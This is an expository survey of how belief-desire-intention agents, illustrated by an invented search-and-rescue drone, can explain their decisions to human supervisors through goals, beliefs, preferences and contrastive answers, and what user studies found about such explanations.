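# Explaining the decisions of belief-desire-intention agents to human supervisors of autonomous systems

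## Background: supervisors, overrides and belief-desire-intention agents

A person supervising a search drone over a river may see it lose height, slow down and leave its planned route, and may have only seconds to decide whether to stop it. The drone's camera may have picked up mist, in which case flying lower and slower is justified because it keeps a person in the water visible. Or the drone may have mistaken a ball for a person and begun to follow it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used both situations in trials of a drone-control display. The supervisor cannot tell the two apart from the drone's movements on a map, and so needs an explanation of the decision that is short enough to use in the time available.

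A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses plans according to its explicit beliefs, its desires (goals) and its intentions (the plans it has committed to). It stores all three as separate items of data, so it can report them. For example, it can report that a drone is following the river because its goal is to find the missing person and it believes that the river is clear. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, cites earlier research showing that people explain their own choices with much the same concepts. The words have a technical sense here, however. A drone "believes" that the river is clear only in the sense that its store of beliefs contains a statement to that effect.

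### Supervision and override

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person makes the plans and approves the actions, and the machine carries them out. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine makes decisions and acts on them while a person supervises. A person on the loop has to find out what the machine is doing and why, whereas a person in the loop already knows, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang point out. Here, "supervisor" means a person on the loop, who watches one or more autonomous systems and can intervene but does not approve every action.

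One machine can fall on both sides of this line. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe DroneResponse, a system for emergency missions that they were developing with firefighters and other responders. A DroneResponse drone with a high autonomy level starts tracking a possible victim as soon as its vision software is confident enough. At a low level it asks a person to confirm the sighting first. The same drone may need no approval at all for its search pattern. (DroneResponse drones are not BDI agents. A state-transition model, which lists the drone's modes and the permitted moves between them, governs their behaviour.)

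An override is any intervention that replaces the agent's decision. It can take several forms, and the river-search scenarios of Agrawal and colleagues supply examples of most of them:

- **Correcting a belief.** A drone that has found a victim decides whether to request a flotation device by comparing the delivery time with the rescue boat's expected arrival. Someone on the boat who knows it is running late can change the arrival time. A supervisor can also tell the drone that the object it has sighted is not a person.
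- **Changing a goal.** The supervisor can send a drone away from its search to check a report received on social media.
- **Forbidding or imposing a plan.** Most drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low. A supervisor can withdraw permission to do so while the drone is on a critical task. When several drones sight the same victim, the supervisor can order a particular one to do the tracking.
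- **Taking manual control.** The supervisor flies the drone directly for a time.

With the low-battery rule, an override can also make the machine more cautious. In a man-overboard scenario that came out of discussions with the US Navy, the system itself switches off the return function once a drone has found someone and no other help is near. The drone then lands on the water when its power fails and serves as a beacon. A person might have reasons to override that decision and switch the return function back on.

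These interventions differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. If the supervisor corrects a belief, the agent still makes the decision and may reach the same one as before. Under manual control, it decides nothing. A supervisor who disagrees with a drone's reasoning can also respond without replacing its current decision. Agrawal and colleagues mention, for example, watching the drone more closely or retraining its vision software after the mission.

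### Situation awareness and automation bias

To intervene well, a supervisor must know what is going on. Research on human operators calls this situation awareness, and the standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as that one of the four drones has slowed down and lost height. Level 2 is understanding it, in this case that the drone did so because it detected mist. Level 3 is foreseeing what comes next, such as that the drone will cover less ground than planned and leave part of its sector unsearched.

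An explanation of a decision relates most directly to level 2. Agrawal and colleagues say it should contain the information the machine had when it decided, the decision itself, and a rationale that a person can understand. A display of positions and battery levels covers level 1 but may do little for the other two levels.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or does despite contrary evidence. An example is a supervisor who accepts the message "tracking person" without looking at the video, which plainly shows a ball. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list automation bias among three well-known problems of highly autonomous systems, along with loss of situation awareness and shifting moral responsibility onto the machine. They expect explanations to ease these problems, since a person who can see the machine's reasoning can judge it. That is plausible, but a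 reason that sounds sensible may also make the supervisor less inclined to check. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger, and in what conditions.

### From Bratman's philosophy to working programs

The BDI model began as an account of human beings. The philosopher Michael Bratman wrote in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures", meaning that people often settle in advance what they will do. He disagreed with the many philosophers who had tried to reduce intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs. In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it, even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. Someone who intends to fly to Montreal on Friday does not reconsider the trip each morning, but works out how to get to the airport. Intentions are thus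 partial plans. People keep them unless something gives them reason to reconsider, and fill in the details as the time approaches.

Bratman argued that commitment lets people act sensibly when there is no time to deliberate, carry out projects that take many steps, and coordinate with others who rely on them. These abilities also matter for a machine working in a changing environment.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic control to make the engineering case for BDI agents. A program that sequences arriving aircraft needs beliefs because no single measurement gives it the state of the world. It receives wind readings from only some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to store and update them. It also needs desires, which are a record of its objectives. These objectives may conflict. For example, landing two particular flights at 19:00 and 19:01 may be incompatible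 with making full use of the runway.

The need for intentions is less obvious. Suppose the program has worked out the best landing sequence and the wind then shifts. Under classical decision theory, it would work out the sequence again, but this takes time, and the wind may shift once more during the calculation. An ordinary computer program would carry the old sequence through to the end, even if it had become impossible. To avoid both problems, Rao and Georgeff stored the chosen course of action as an intention, together with conditions for giving it up. In their air traffic system OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, a change in the wind alone did not make the scheduling agent drop a sequence. The agent kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time.

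Rao and Georgeff called this kind of agent "single-minded". A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, and an "open-minded" one will drop a commitment when its beliefs or desires change. The choice of commitment strategy matters to a supervisor because an agent that carries on after conditions have changed may be malfunctioning, or it may be behaving as its designers intended.

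Rao and Georgeff conceded that a system could fit the theory without having separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They recommended having them anyway, partly because they are useful when the system has to communicate with people. The argument that BDI agents can explain themselves goes back at least to that remark.

Their full theory was a logic of possible worlds, much too slow to run in real time. The practical version kept only beliefs about the current state of the world and drew its options from a library of plans that programmers had written. Rao (1996) then tried to close the remaining gap between theory and practice with a programming language, AgentSpeak(L). Its best-known implementation is Jason, an interpreter written in Java. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan survey this family of languages and find that the basic components and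 main steps have stayed largely constant, though each language elaborates them differently.

A plan in these languages typically has three parts. The trigger names the event that makes the plan worth considering, such as a new goal. The context condition states what the agent must believe for the plan to be available. The body lists the steps, which may be actions, changes to beliefs, or sub-goals that need their own plans.

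### One reasoning cycle

A BDI agent runs the same loop over and over. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, a University of Liverpool lecture, goes through Jason's version in detail. In outline:

1. **Update beliefs.** The interpreter takes in the latest perceptions as symbolic statements, for example that box 1 is red. It adds statements that are new and deletes those that the agent no longer perceives. Every such change creates an event, and so does every new goal.
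2. **Select an event.** The agent handles one event per cycle. By default Jason takes the one that has waited longest.
3. **Find the relevant plans.** These are all the plans in the library whose trigger matches the event.
4. **Check the context conditions.** A relevant plan is applicable if its context condition follows from the agent's current beliefs. The interpreter sets the others aside.
5. **Choose one applicable plan.** A selection function makes the choice. Programmers can write their own; Jason's default works through the applicable plans in order and takes the first.
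6. **Form or extend an intention.** If the event came from outside, the chosen plan starts a new intention. If the event was a sub-goal of a plan already under way, the chosen plan goes on top of that plan. An intention is thus a stack of plans, with the most detailed one uppermost.
7. **Act.** The agent selects one of its intentions and carries out the next step. If the step is an action, the agent performs it. If it is a sub-goal, the step creates a new event, and the agent must find a plan for it.

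Step 5 matters to a supervisor because the context conditions of more than one plan often hold, and the agent's beliefs then do not determine which plan it adopts. If the programmer has written a selection function that compares costs or risks, there is a substantive reason for the choice. Under the default, the agent may choose one plan over another only because it comes earlier in the program.

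In step 4, the context condition governs whether a plan may start. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check made when the agent is selecting a plan for an event. Unless the programmer adds something to prevent this, a plan can continue after its context condition has become false.

A plan can fail because an action does not succeed, a test of some belief comes out false, or a sub-goal has no applicable plan. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) defines a formal semantics for AgentSpeak in which the interpreter discards an event with no applicable plan, but in practice such a case normally triggers a failure mechanism. When a plan for reaching a goal fails, Jason generates a new event recording the failure, and programmers can write plans that respond to it.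 The simplest response is to adopt the same goal again. The agent then repeats the cycle with its current beliefs and may well choose a different plan.

Some BDI languages have built-in support for switching to another plan when one fails. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use one such language, CAN, to program a simulated drone that retrieves objects. The drone has five plans for this task. Three fly different routes and apply only if the engine and sensors are working. The fourth returns the drone to base if a sensor fails, and the fifth lands and parks it if the engine fails. Each of the three flight plans also has a failure condition, so a fault in mid-flight ends the plan and one of the recovery plans can take over. To a person watching, the drone seems to abandon its errand without warning, but the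 program has moved to the next applicable plan for the same task.

Archibald and colleagues noticed that the original rules of CAN removed finished and failed intentions in the same way, leaving supervisors no record of which had happened. They added labels marking each task as pending, active, successful or failed.

Bordini and colleagues identify another gap, which is that in most BDI languages a change of belief can trigger a plan directly, without any goal. For example, a robot may have a plan that amounts to "if the battery is low, go to the charger". The designer presumably wanted to keep the battery above some level, but the program does not contain that goal. An explanation of the robot's behaviour can therefore include the belief that triggered the plan, but no goal. Bordini and colleagues propose a form of plan that ties every reaction to an explicit goal, and have built it into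 Jason and another language, ASTRA. They wanted better-organised programs, but the change would also allow explanations to include the goal behind a reaction.

### What the agent decides in a robot

A BDI agent is rarely all of a robot's software. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual division. A control system handles continuous tasks, such as holding a course or speed, with tight loops between sensors and motors. The agent makes the high-level choices about which goal to pursue, which plan to use and when to switch to another. In their example of a ruptured fuel line, adjusting valves from moment to moment is ordinary control, but recognising the rupture and bringing another line into use requires a decision.

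A small maze-exploring robot in *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) has the same division. Its programmers wrote the deliberation in AgentSpeak and the code for perception and action in C/C++. Line sensors detect junctions and open paths, the agent decides which way to turn, and the motors carry out the turn.

Sensor measurements, such as a camera's pixels, must be turned into statements the agent can use, such as "riverClear". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that the abstract BDI model does not generally treat perception as an explicit component. In practice, this step is often done with machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey many combinations of the two in which a learned model performs perceptual tasks that would be hard to manage with symbols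 alone.

The division limits what a BDI explanation can cover. The agent can report that it followed the river because it believed the river was clear. It generally cannot report why the vision software classified the river as clear, since that happened before the belief existed. Because beliefs can be wrong, Dennis and colleagues try to prove only that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, and do not claim that nothing bad will happen. A supervisor has to draw the same distinction, since a drone that flies into a cable may have decided correctly based on a false belief, in which case the fault lies in its perception.

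### A running example

The drone in this example is invented for illustration. It is looking for a missing person in a valley with a river and a road. Its library of plans forms a goal-plan tree, a diagram that shows a goal, the alternative ways of reaching it, and the sub-goals and actions that each way involves:

```
findPerson  (choose one)
|
|-- searchBySector   needs: battery above 40%
|     (do in sequence)
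|     1. chooseRoute  (choose one)
|          |-- flyRiver   needs: riverClear
|          |-- flyRoad    needs: roadOpen
|     2. sweep
|
|-- returnToBase     always available
|
|-- askOperator      needs: radio link
```

In the definition Winikoff uses, each node of such a tree is either an action, which has no children, or a goal, which has at least one. The type of a goal node determines what the agent does with its children. Here findPerson and chooseRoute are choices, where the agent picks one child whose condition holds, and searchBySector is a sequence, where it does every child in order. Winikoff also allows two kinds of choice that the example doesn't use, one in which the agent must consider the options in a fixed order and one in which no two options are ever available together.

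Written as an AgentSpeak plan, the first option would look roughly like this:

```
+!findPerson : battery(B) & B > 40 <- !chooseRoute; sweep.
```

The trigger, before the colon, is the adoption of the goal findPerson. The context condition is between the colon and the arrow, and the body is after the arrow. The exclamation mark in the body indicates that chooseRoute is a sub-goal rather than an action.

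The drone's relevant beliefs are that the battery is at 62%, the radio link is down, the river is clear and the road is open. The drone would use the radio link to ask its operator a question. A separate, slower channel carries status reports and the supervisor's commands, so the supervisor can still watch the drone and override it.

When the drone adopts the goal findPerson, all three options are relevant. Two are applicable: searchBySector, because 62% is above the threshold, and returnToBase, which has no condition. The third, askOperator, is not applicable because the link is down. The drone chooses searchBySector, which becomes its intention. The first step is the sub-goal chooseRoute, which starts another round of selection. Both routes are applicable, and the drone chooses flyRiver. After flying the river route, it will sweep the sector with its camera. The trace, which is the recorded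 sequence of the agent's actions, will be flyRiver, sweep. A fuller trace would also record the beliefs and plan choices behind each step.

The context conditions left two decisions open. The drone went searching when it could have returned to base, and it took the river when it could have taken the road. Its beliefs show that the options it took were available, but not why it chose them over the others. An explanation that cited only beliefs would leave out what a supervisor is likely to question.

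If the river route fails partway, for example because of strong gusts, the drone can switch to the road, provided the programmer has allowed for a retry and the drone still believes the road is open. The display would show a sudden turn away from the water. If nothing fails but the battery falls to 38% during the sweep, the drone carries on, because its program tests the 40% threshold only when it chooses searchBySector. A supervisor who knows the threshold and expects the drone to turn back at 38% has misread the rule, but may still be right to call the drone home.

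## Explaining an action by beliefs, goals and preferences

A supervisor who asks why a drone flew along a river could get several true answers: its motors turned it that way, its camera software had labelled the water as unobstructed, or it was searching the sector and the river was clear. The last answer resembles how people usually explain their own conduct, by what they wanted and what they thought was true. The psychologist Bertram Malle has described in detail what such explanations consist of, and much of the research on explaining BDI agents draws on his account.

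### What counts as a reason

Attribution theory, an older school of psychology, sorted explanations of behaviour by whether the cause lay inside the person, such as a lack of skill, or outside, such as the weather. Malle objected that this ignores whether the person acted intentionally. For example, ice is an outside cause both when it makes one person slip and when it leads another to decide to stay at home, but only the second person acts for a reason.

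Harbers, Broekens and colleagues outline Malle's alternative scheme in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*. In this scheme, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional behaviour in three ways. The most common of the three is to give a reason, meaning the beliefs and goals on which the person acted. A causal history explains where those beliefs and goals came from, and an enabling factor is a capability that made the action possible. If a gust blows the drone off course, the gust is simply a cause. The drone's belief that the river was clear is a reason for flying there. How the camera software labelled the water is part of the causal history of that belief, and the drone's ability to hold a course in wind is an enabling factor.

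Malle recognises three types of reason: desires, beliefs and valuings. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues explain that a valuing expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its result, and give the example of someone appreciating snow. The paper represents valuings as preferences among options so that a program can use them. This changes the idea slightly, because a preference compares at least two options, whereas someone can like snow without comparing it to anything.

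A reason explanation of a BDI agent's action lists the beliefs, goals and valuings on which the agent chose that action. A mechanical account of a drone's action would instead describe motors and air. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a mechanical stance, which deals with physical objects and their interactions; a design stance, which deals with purposes and functions; and an intentional stance, which deals with beliefs and desires. All three can be correct about the same drone. A technician with a faulty rotor needs the mechanical account, but a supervisor deciding whether to let the drone continue can do more with a belief or a goal, because the supervisor can compare it with what they know.

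According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a log typically stores all the agent's past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals when someone asks for an explanation. The drone's log might record every change in its battery level during the flight, but the algorithm needs only the level at the moment of decision to explain the choice of the river.

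Sado and colleagues also describe post-hoc explanation, which need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. A BDI agent also explains a decision after making it, but it can look up its beliefs instead of reconstructing them. Debrief, a 1994 system that explained the behaviour of simulated characters in training exercises, had no access to a character's actual beliefs, as Harbers and colleagues note, and had to infer them. Such an inference can be plausible but wrong, because different beliefs can lead to the same action.

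### Should machines talk this way?

The main argument for explaining machines by their beliefs, goals and preferences is that people already know these concepts. Winikoff and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Maartje de Graaf and Malle, in which people used beliefs and desires to explain what robots did. If people think about robots this way without prompting, an explanation in the same terms should be easier to follow than one that requires learning new concepts.

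Beliefs and desires also carry different information. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, by Kopecka, Such and Luck, draws on Malle's finding that desires are fairly easy to infer from an action because people in a familiar situation tend to want similar things. Beliefs are harder to infer. A supervisor who watches the drone go back and forth over a sector can guess that it is searching, but cannot tell from the map that it believes its radio link is down.

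The objection is that such language invites people to credit the machine with a mind. Kopecka and colleagues report Malle's point that beliefs suggest deliberation, so people who want to present someone as rational tend to mention that person's beliefs. A drone that reports what it "believed" may therefore seem to have weighed the situation more carefully than it did. A person who believed the river was clear would probably also have thought about power lines, but the drone takes them into account only if a programmer has provided for it.

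Harbers and colleagues take the practical view that the model behind an explanation need not resemble human reasoning as long as the explanation is useful. The wording can also be more modest. "River clear at last check" conveys the same belief as "I believed the river was clear" but suggests less strongly that the drone thinks. With either wording, a supervisor still needs to know that the drone considered nothing outside its plans.

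### Fixed patterns: the goal, the belief or the next step

Harbers, Broekens and their co-workers were building characters for virtual training, such as the simulated colleagues of a trainee firefighter. Trainees had to understand why the characters acted as they did, and instructors were not always on hand to tell them. The characters were BDI agents whose goals formed a tree like the drone's. Listing every belief and goal behind an action would have made the explanations long and mostly irrelevant, so the researchers defined patterns that each pick one item from a fixed place in the tree. The main patterns give these answers for flyRiver:

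- The parent goal is the goal directly above the action, here chooseRoute.
- The enabling belief is the condition directly above the action, here that the river is clear.
- The next step is the goal or action that follows, here sweep.

Citing the parent goal explains little here, since "I flew along the river in order to choose a route" adds almost no information. Harbers and colleagues noticed the same flaw in saying that someone cycles to the shop because they want to go to the shop. When an action is one of several alternatives, they recommend citing the goal one level higher, such as buying ingredients. For the drone, that goal would be searchBySector.

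Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, tested the patterns in 2010 with a simulated cook making pancakes, a task simple enough for ordinary people to count as experts. They divided 30 participants into three groups of ten. Each group rated explanations of one pattern for the same 11 actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers expected the best pattern to depend on how an action relates to its parent goal. Harbers and colleagues give the average usefulness scores, leaving out one action:

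| How the action relates to its parent goal | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several that the agent must do, in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One of several alternatives | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One step in a fixed sequence | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The best pattern did depend on the action, though not quite as the researchers had predicted. Citing the next step worked well for actions that the cook could do in any order and badly for the others. Citing the parent goal worked slightly better on average. However, no pattern scored highly on a scale with a midpoint of 3. When participants saw the cook's whole goal tree and marked what they would cite, they often chose a belief and a goal together. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides its parent goal.

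Two related studies had different results for beliefs. In one, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a scenario of a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two, and the researchers could classify every element as either a belief or a goal. When offered ready-made explanations of the same actions, the instructors generally preferred goals. In the other study, 20 people with no firefighting experience chose among four explanations for each of 16 actions by a leading firefighter. When the action was one of several alternatives, they chose the enabling belief 85% of the time.

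The drone's choice of the river is an action of that type, so the novices' preference for the belief conflicts with the cooks' higher ratings for the parent goal. Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, because people who know a task can supply the details themselves, while newcomers need to be told the beliefs they cannot infer. Their suggestion fits Malle's finding, but the studies also differed in subject matter and in what participants had to do. Harbers and colleagues chose the parent goal together with the enabling belief as the default explanation. This combination also did best in a later survey by Kopecka and colleagues about a household robot.

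They also warned programmers that two agents can behave identically but give different explanations, because the explanation depends on how the programmer arranged the tree. They suggested adding conditions that are always true, which would never affect the agent's behavior but would add useful background to its explanations. This may help a trainee, but a supervisor might think such a condition could have changed the decision.

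### An algorithm that includes the alternatives

The fixed patterns explain what an action was for and what made it possible, but not why the agent chose it over the other available actions. Winikoff and colleagues consider the choice between options central to explanation, and their algorithm collects reasons at every choice that led to the action. It needs the goal-plan tree, the trace and the action in question. If the action is not in the trace, the explanation is that the agent did not do it.

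Otherwise the answer is a set of explanatory factors. In the notation that Winikoff uses in his 2026 restatement, a factor is a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V), and "V: M < N" means that the agent preferred N to M. His version has five main rules, applied here to the question "why flyRiver?":

1. Include every goal above the action, except goals that are a choice between options. The option taken is more informative than the choice itself, as "I want to get office coffee" is more informative than "I want to get coffee". Above flyRiver are chooseRoute, searchBySector and findPerson. Only searchBySector is not a choice, so it is the one goal in the answer.
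2. Include the preconditions of the action and of all actions before it, leaving out those that an earlier action necessarily brought about. A precondition is something that must be true for the action itself to work. Getting coffee at a shop requires being at the shop, but walking there has already seen to that. The drone's tree specifies no preconditions, so this rule adds nothing.
3. Include the conditions along the chosen branch. The drone could reach flyRiver only because the battery was above 40%, which made searchBySector available, and because the river was clear.
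4. At each choice above the action, include the conditions that failed and so ruled out other options. The drone could not choose askOperator because there was no radio link.
5. At each choice above the action, add a valuing for every other option that was available. The drone could have returned to base or flown along the road, so it must have preferred searching to returning and the river to the road.

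The complete answer has six factors:

```
D: searchBySector
B: battery > 40%
B: riverClear
B: not radioLink
V: returnToBase < searchBySector
V: flyRoad < flyRiver
```

On the supervisor's display they might read:

> I flew along the river because I am searching this sector. When I decided, the battery was above 40% and the river was clear. I could not ask the operator because the radio link was down. I preferred searching to returning to base, and the river to the road.

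Beliefs, goals and preferences each give the supervisor something different to check and suggest a different override. If a boat has just reported a cable across the river, the belief that the river is clear is wrong, and the supervisor can correct it. If another team has found the missing person, the beliefs may all be true but the goal is out of date. If someone has found the person's car beside the road, the supervisor may accept every belief and the goal but still want to override the agent's preference and impose the road route.

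The explanation mentions the radio link because Rule 4 lists the failed condition of every unavailable option, whether or not the agent would have chosen that option. A reader could easily take this to mean that the drone would have asked for help if the link had been working, but it might still have gone straight to the river.

The valuings need even more care. Under rule 5, the algorithm infers a preference from the fact that the agent did not take an available option. "I preferred the river to the road" may therefore mean only "I chose the river when I could have chosen the road". The supervisor learns that the road was available, which is useful, but not what was better about the river.

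The type of choice also matters. The six factors assume that the drone was free to pick any available option. If it instead considers its options in a fixed order and takes the first available one, as Jason does by default, Winikoff's rules produce no valuings and include failed conditions only for options earlier in the order. If the drone's options are in the order shown in its tree, the answer shrinks to the goal and two beliefs, battery above 40% and river clear, because nothing came before the options it took. This avoids inventing a preference, but it doesn't explain to the supervisor why the river came before the road. For options that can never be available together, the rules leave out both valuings and failed conditions, since the condition that held already implies that the others did not.

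### Giving grounds for a preference

Winikoff and colleagues make valuings more informative by having the programmer label each option with its effects. In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, can get coffee in three places. The kitchen coffee is free but bad, and the machine needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has good coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only when Ann is there. A shop sells very good coffee, but it isn't free. The labels record quality, cost and distance, and the program also stores how important each one is.

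A second algorithm turns the factors into English and uses the labels to explain why one option was better. If quality matters most, the explanation for going to the shop is that its coffee is the best. If Jo goes to the kitchen anyway, the explanation is that the kitchen was cheaper and closer, even though quality is the most important attribute. A drone's routes could have labels for flying time and for how much of the likely search area the camera would cover. "I preferred the river to the road" could then become "The river route covers more of the area where the person may be, and coverage matters most", and a supervisor could dispute that reasoning.

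The 2021 framework had two further kinds of factor. The first, a link, explains an action by a later action that depends on it, as when Jo goes to the kitchen to get coffee there. The second is an option that the agent tried without success. If Jo sets off for Ann's office and finds that Ann has left for a meeting, the explanation of why Jo then goes to the shop includes the failed attempt.

Failed attempts may be among the most useful things for a supervisor to hear about. Suppose that gusts force the drone to give up the river and turn towards the road. The answer to "why flyRoad?" would contain the goal of searching the sector; the beliefs that the battery was above 40%, the road was open and the link was down; the preference for searching over returning to base; and the fact that the drone had tried the river and failed. That last fact would explain the sudden turn on the map. The answer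 would still not mention the gusts, because the failed-attempt factor identifies only what failed, not why.

The algorithm runs in linear time, so the size of the tree should not be much of an obstacle. But a tree has trouble representing repetition. If the drone flies along the river at noon and again at three, the tree has only one flyRiver node, although the battery level and the state of the road may have changed in between. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues instead take the factors from a time-stamped record of the plans the agent carried out, so each belief, goal and valuing is recorded with the time at which it affected the decision. They have a working prototype for agents written in Jason. The time also matters when the drone's battery falls to 38% during its sweep, because "battery above 40%" was true when the drone made its decision but is false by the time the supervisor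 reads it.

### What people preferred

Two surveys tested whether people like explanations of this kind. The first, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise in *Why Bad Coffee?*, used Jo's search for coffee. Its 109 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were randomly assigned to three groups. Each group read about a different choice by Jo and ranked five explanations of it. Of the two highest-ranked explanations, one combined a valuing with beliefs ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money") and the other gave a specific comparison ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). Both ranked above an explanation that gave only beliefs and one that followed Harbers's approach by giving a goal and an enabling belief. The vague valuing "This is the best possible coffee available" alone came last in two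 of the three groups. It ranked higher in the group that read that Jo went to the shop, because it was a good reason for that choice.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, recruited 74 people through lectures at a business school, university email and social media. The participants imagined that they usually walk or cycle home, but that today a phone assistant called SAM has bought them a bus ticket without asking, and they press a button marked "please explain". They rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, and then ranked the explanations.

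The most preferred explanation combined beliefs with a valuing: no bicycle was available, there was money for the bus, and the bus was the quickest way home, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user. The valuing alone and a full version that added the goal and a link ranked next, with no significant difference between them. Beliefs alone and beliefs with a goal ranked last, again with no significant difference between them.

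Winikoff and Sidorenko also estimated how much each ingredient of an explanation changed the odds that people would prefer it. Including a valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, beliefs by about 2.3 and a goal by about 1.7, though the difference between beliefs and goals was not significant. Including a link cut the odds by more than two thirds. Only one explanation contained a link, and it was the longest, so the researchers did not recommend dropping links on this evidence.

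They concluded that explanations with a single factor, as in the earlier work on fixed patterns, are too short. The ranking supports this only in part. Explanations that gave only beliefs ranked low, but adding a goal did not significantly improve their position, and explanations that gave only a valuing ranked as high as the full version. The content of an explanation seems to have mattered more than how many kinds of factor it included.

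The valuings in both surveys also gave a reason for the preference, such as speed, quality or price. Neither survey tested a preference without a reason, such as "I preferred the river to the road", which is the only kind the basic rules produce for the drone. The results therefore support labelling options with their effects more than they support simply adding valuings.

The surveys measured which explanations people liked in scenarios about a cup of coffee and a bus ride. Participants had plenty of time to read and no decisions to override. One question in the SAM survey asked people whether they agreed that they trusted SAM because it could explain its actions, wording that presupposes much of what the question was meant to measure. Answers to this question correlated moderately (0.46) with people's general trust in technology.

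The drone's six factors are a lot to read while it is moving, and a larger tree would produce more. The navy instructors' own explanations had 1.3 elements on average, the pancake cooks marked 1.7, and the favourite explanation in the SAM survey had three statements. The algorithm can leave out some factors if the supervisor asks why the drone took the river instead of the road.

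## Answering "why this instead of that?"

In a contrastive question, a supervisor asks why one thing happened instead of another, as in "why did you fly along the river instead of the road?" What happened (flying along the river) is called the fact, and the alternative (flying along the road) is called the foil. The foil shows what the supervisor takes for granted. A supervisor who asks this question accepts that the drone should be searching, so replying that the battery was above 40% would be true but unhelpful.

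*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophy and psychology by the computer scientist Tim Miller, prompted much of the AI research on such questions. One of its examples asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

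A counterfactual question is about something that did not happen, such as "what would you have done if the river had been blocked?" To answer it, the drone has to work out a decision it never faced, whereas for a contrastive question it looks up its reasons for a decision it made. With the river blocked, it would have taken the road, the only other route. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people often confuse the two kinds of question. The distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes.

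A supervisor might ask about two events that both happened, such as why the drone followed the river at noon but the road at three. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats these questions as a separate type because the answer depends on what changed between the two occasions. The method described next does not cover them, since its foil must be something the agent did not do.

### Filtering the full explanation

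Winikoff starts from the full explanation of an action and uses the foil as a filter. The filter keeps only what bears on the difference between the action and the foil:

- **Goals.** It drops every goal that lies above both the action and the foil in the goal-plan tree, since the agent would have had that goal either way.
- **Conditions on the branch.** It drops these on the same principle, and keeps the conditions that apply only to the branch the agent took.
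- **Preconditions.** It keeps those of the action itself and drops those of earlier actions.
- **Choices.** It finds the lowest goal that lies above both the action and the foil, which is where the two part. It keeps the failed conditions and valuings from that choice and from any choice below it on the way to the action, and drops those from higher up.

The full explanation of flyRiver had six factors. If the foil is flyRoad, the two part at chooseRoute. The goal searchBySector and the battery condition lie above that point and apply to both routes, so they go. The missing radio link and the preference for searching over returning belong to the earlier choice at findPerson, so they go too. Two factors remain:

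```
B: riverClear
V: flyRoad < flyRiver
```

On the display, this might read "The river was clear, and I preferred it to the road."

The rule about preconditions makes no difference here, because the drone's actions have none. But suppose searchBySector began with a take-off that needed clearance. The full explanation of flyRiver would mention the clearance, and the contrastive one would not. Winikoff argues that a person who asks about flyRiver is indicating that it was the first action they did not expect, so nothing before it needs explaining. This is reasonable if both people in the conversation have seen the whole flight, but a supervisor who has just looked up from another screen may ask about the river because it is the first thing they noticed.

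Since the road was also open, only the preference separates the two routes, and that preference is still unexplained. If the road had been closed, the complete answer would have been that the river was clear and the road was not open. If the drone takes the first available route in a fixed order, the only answer left is that the river was clear.

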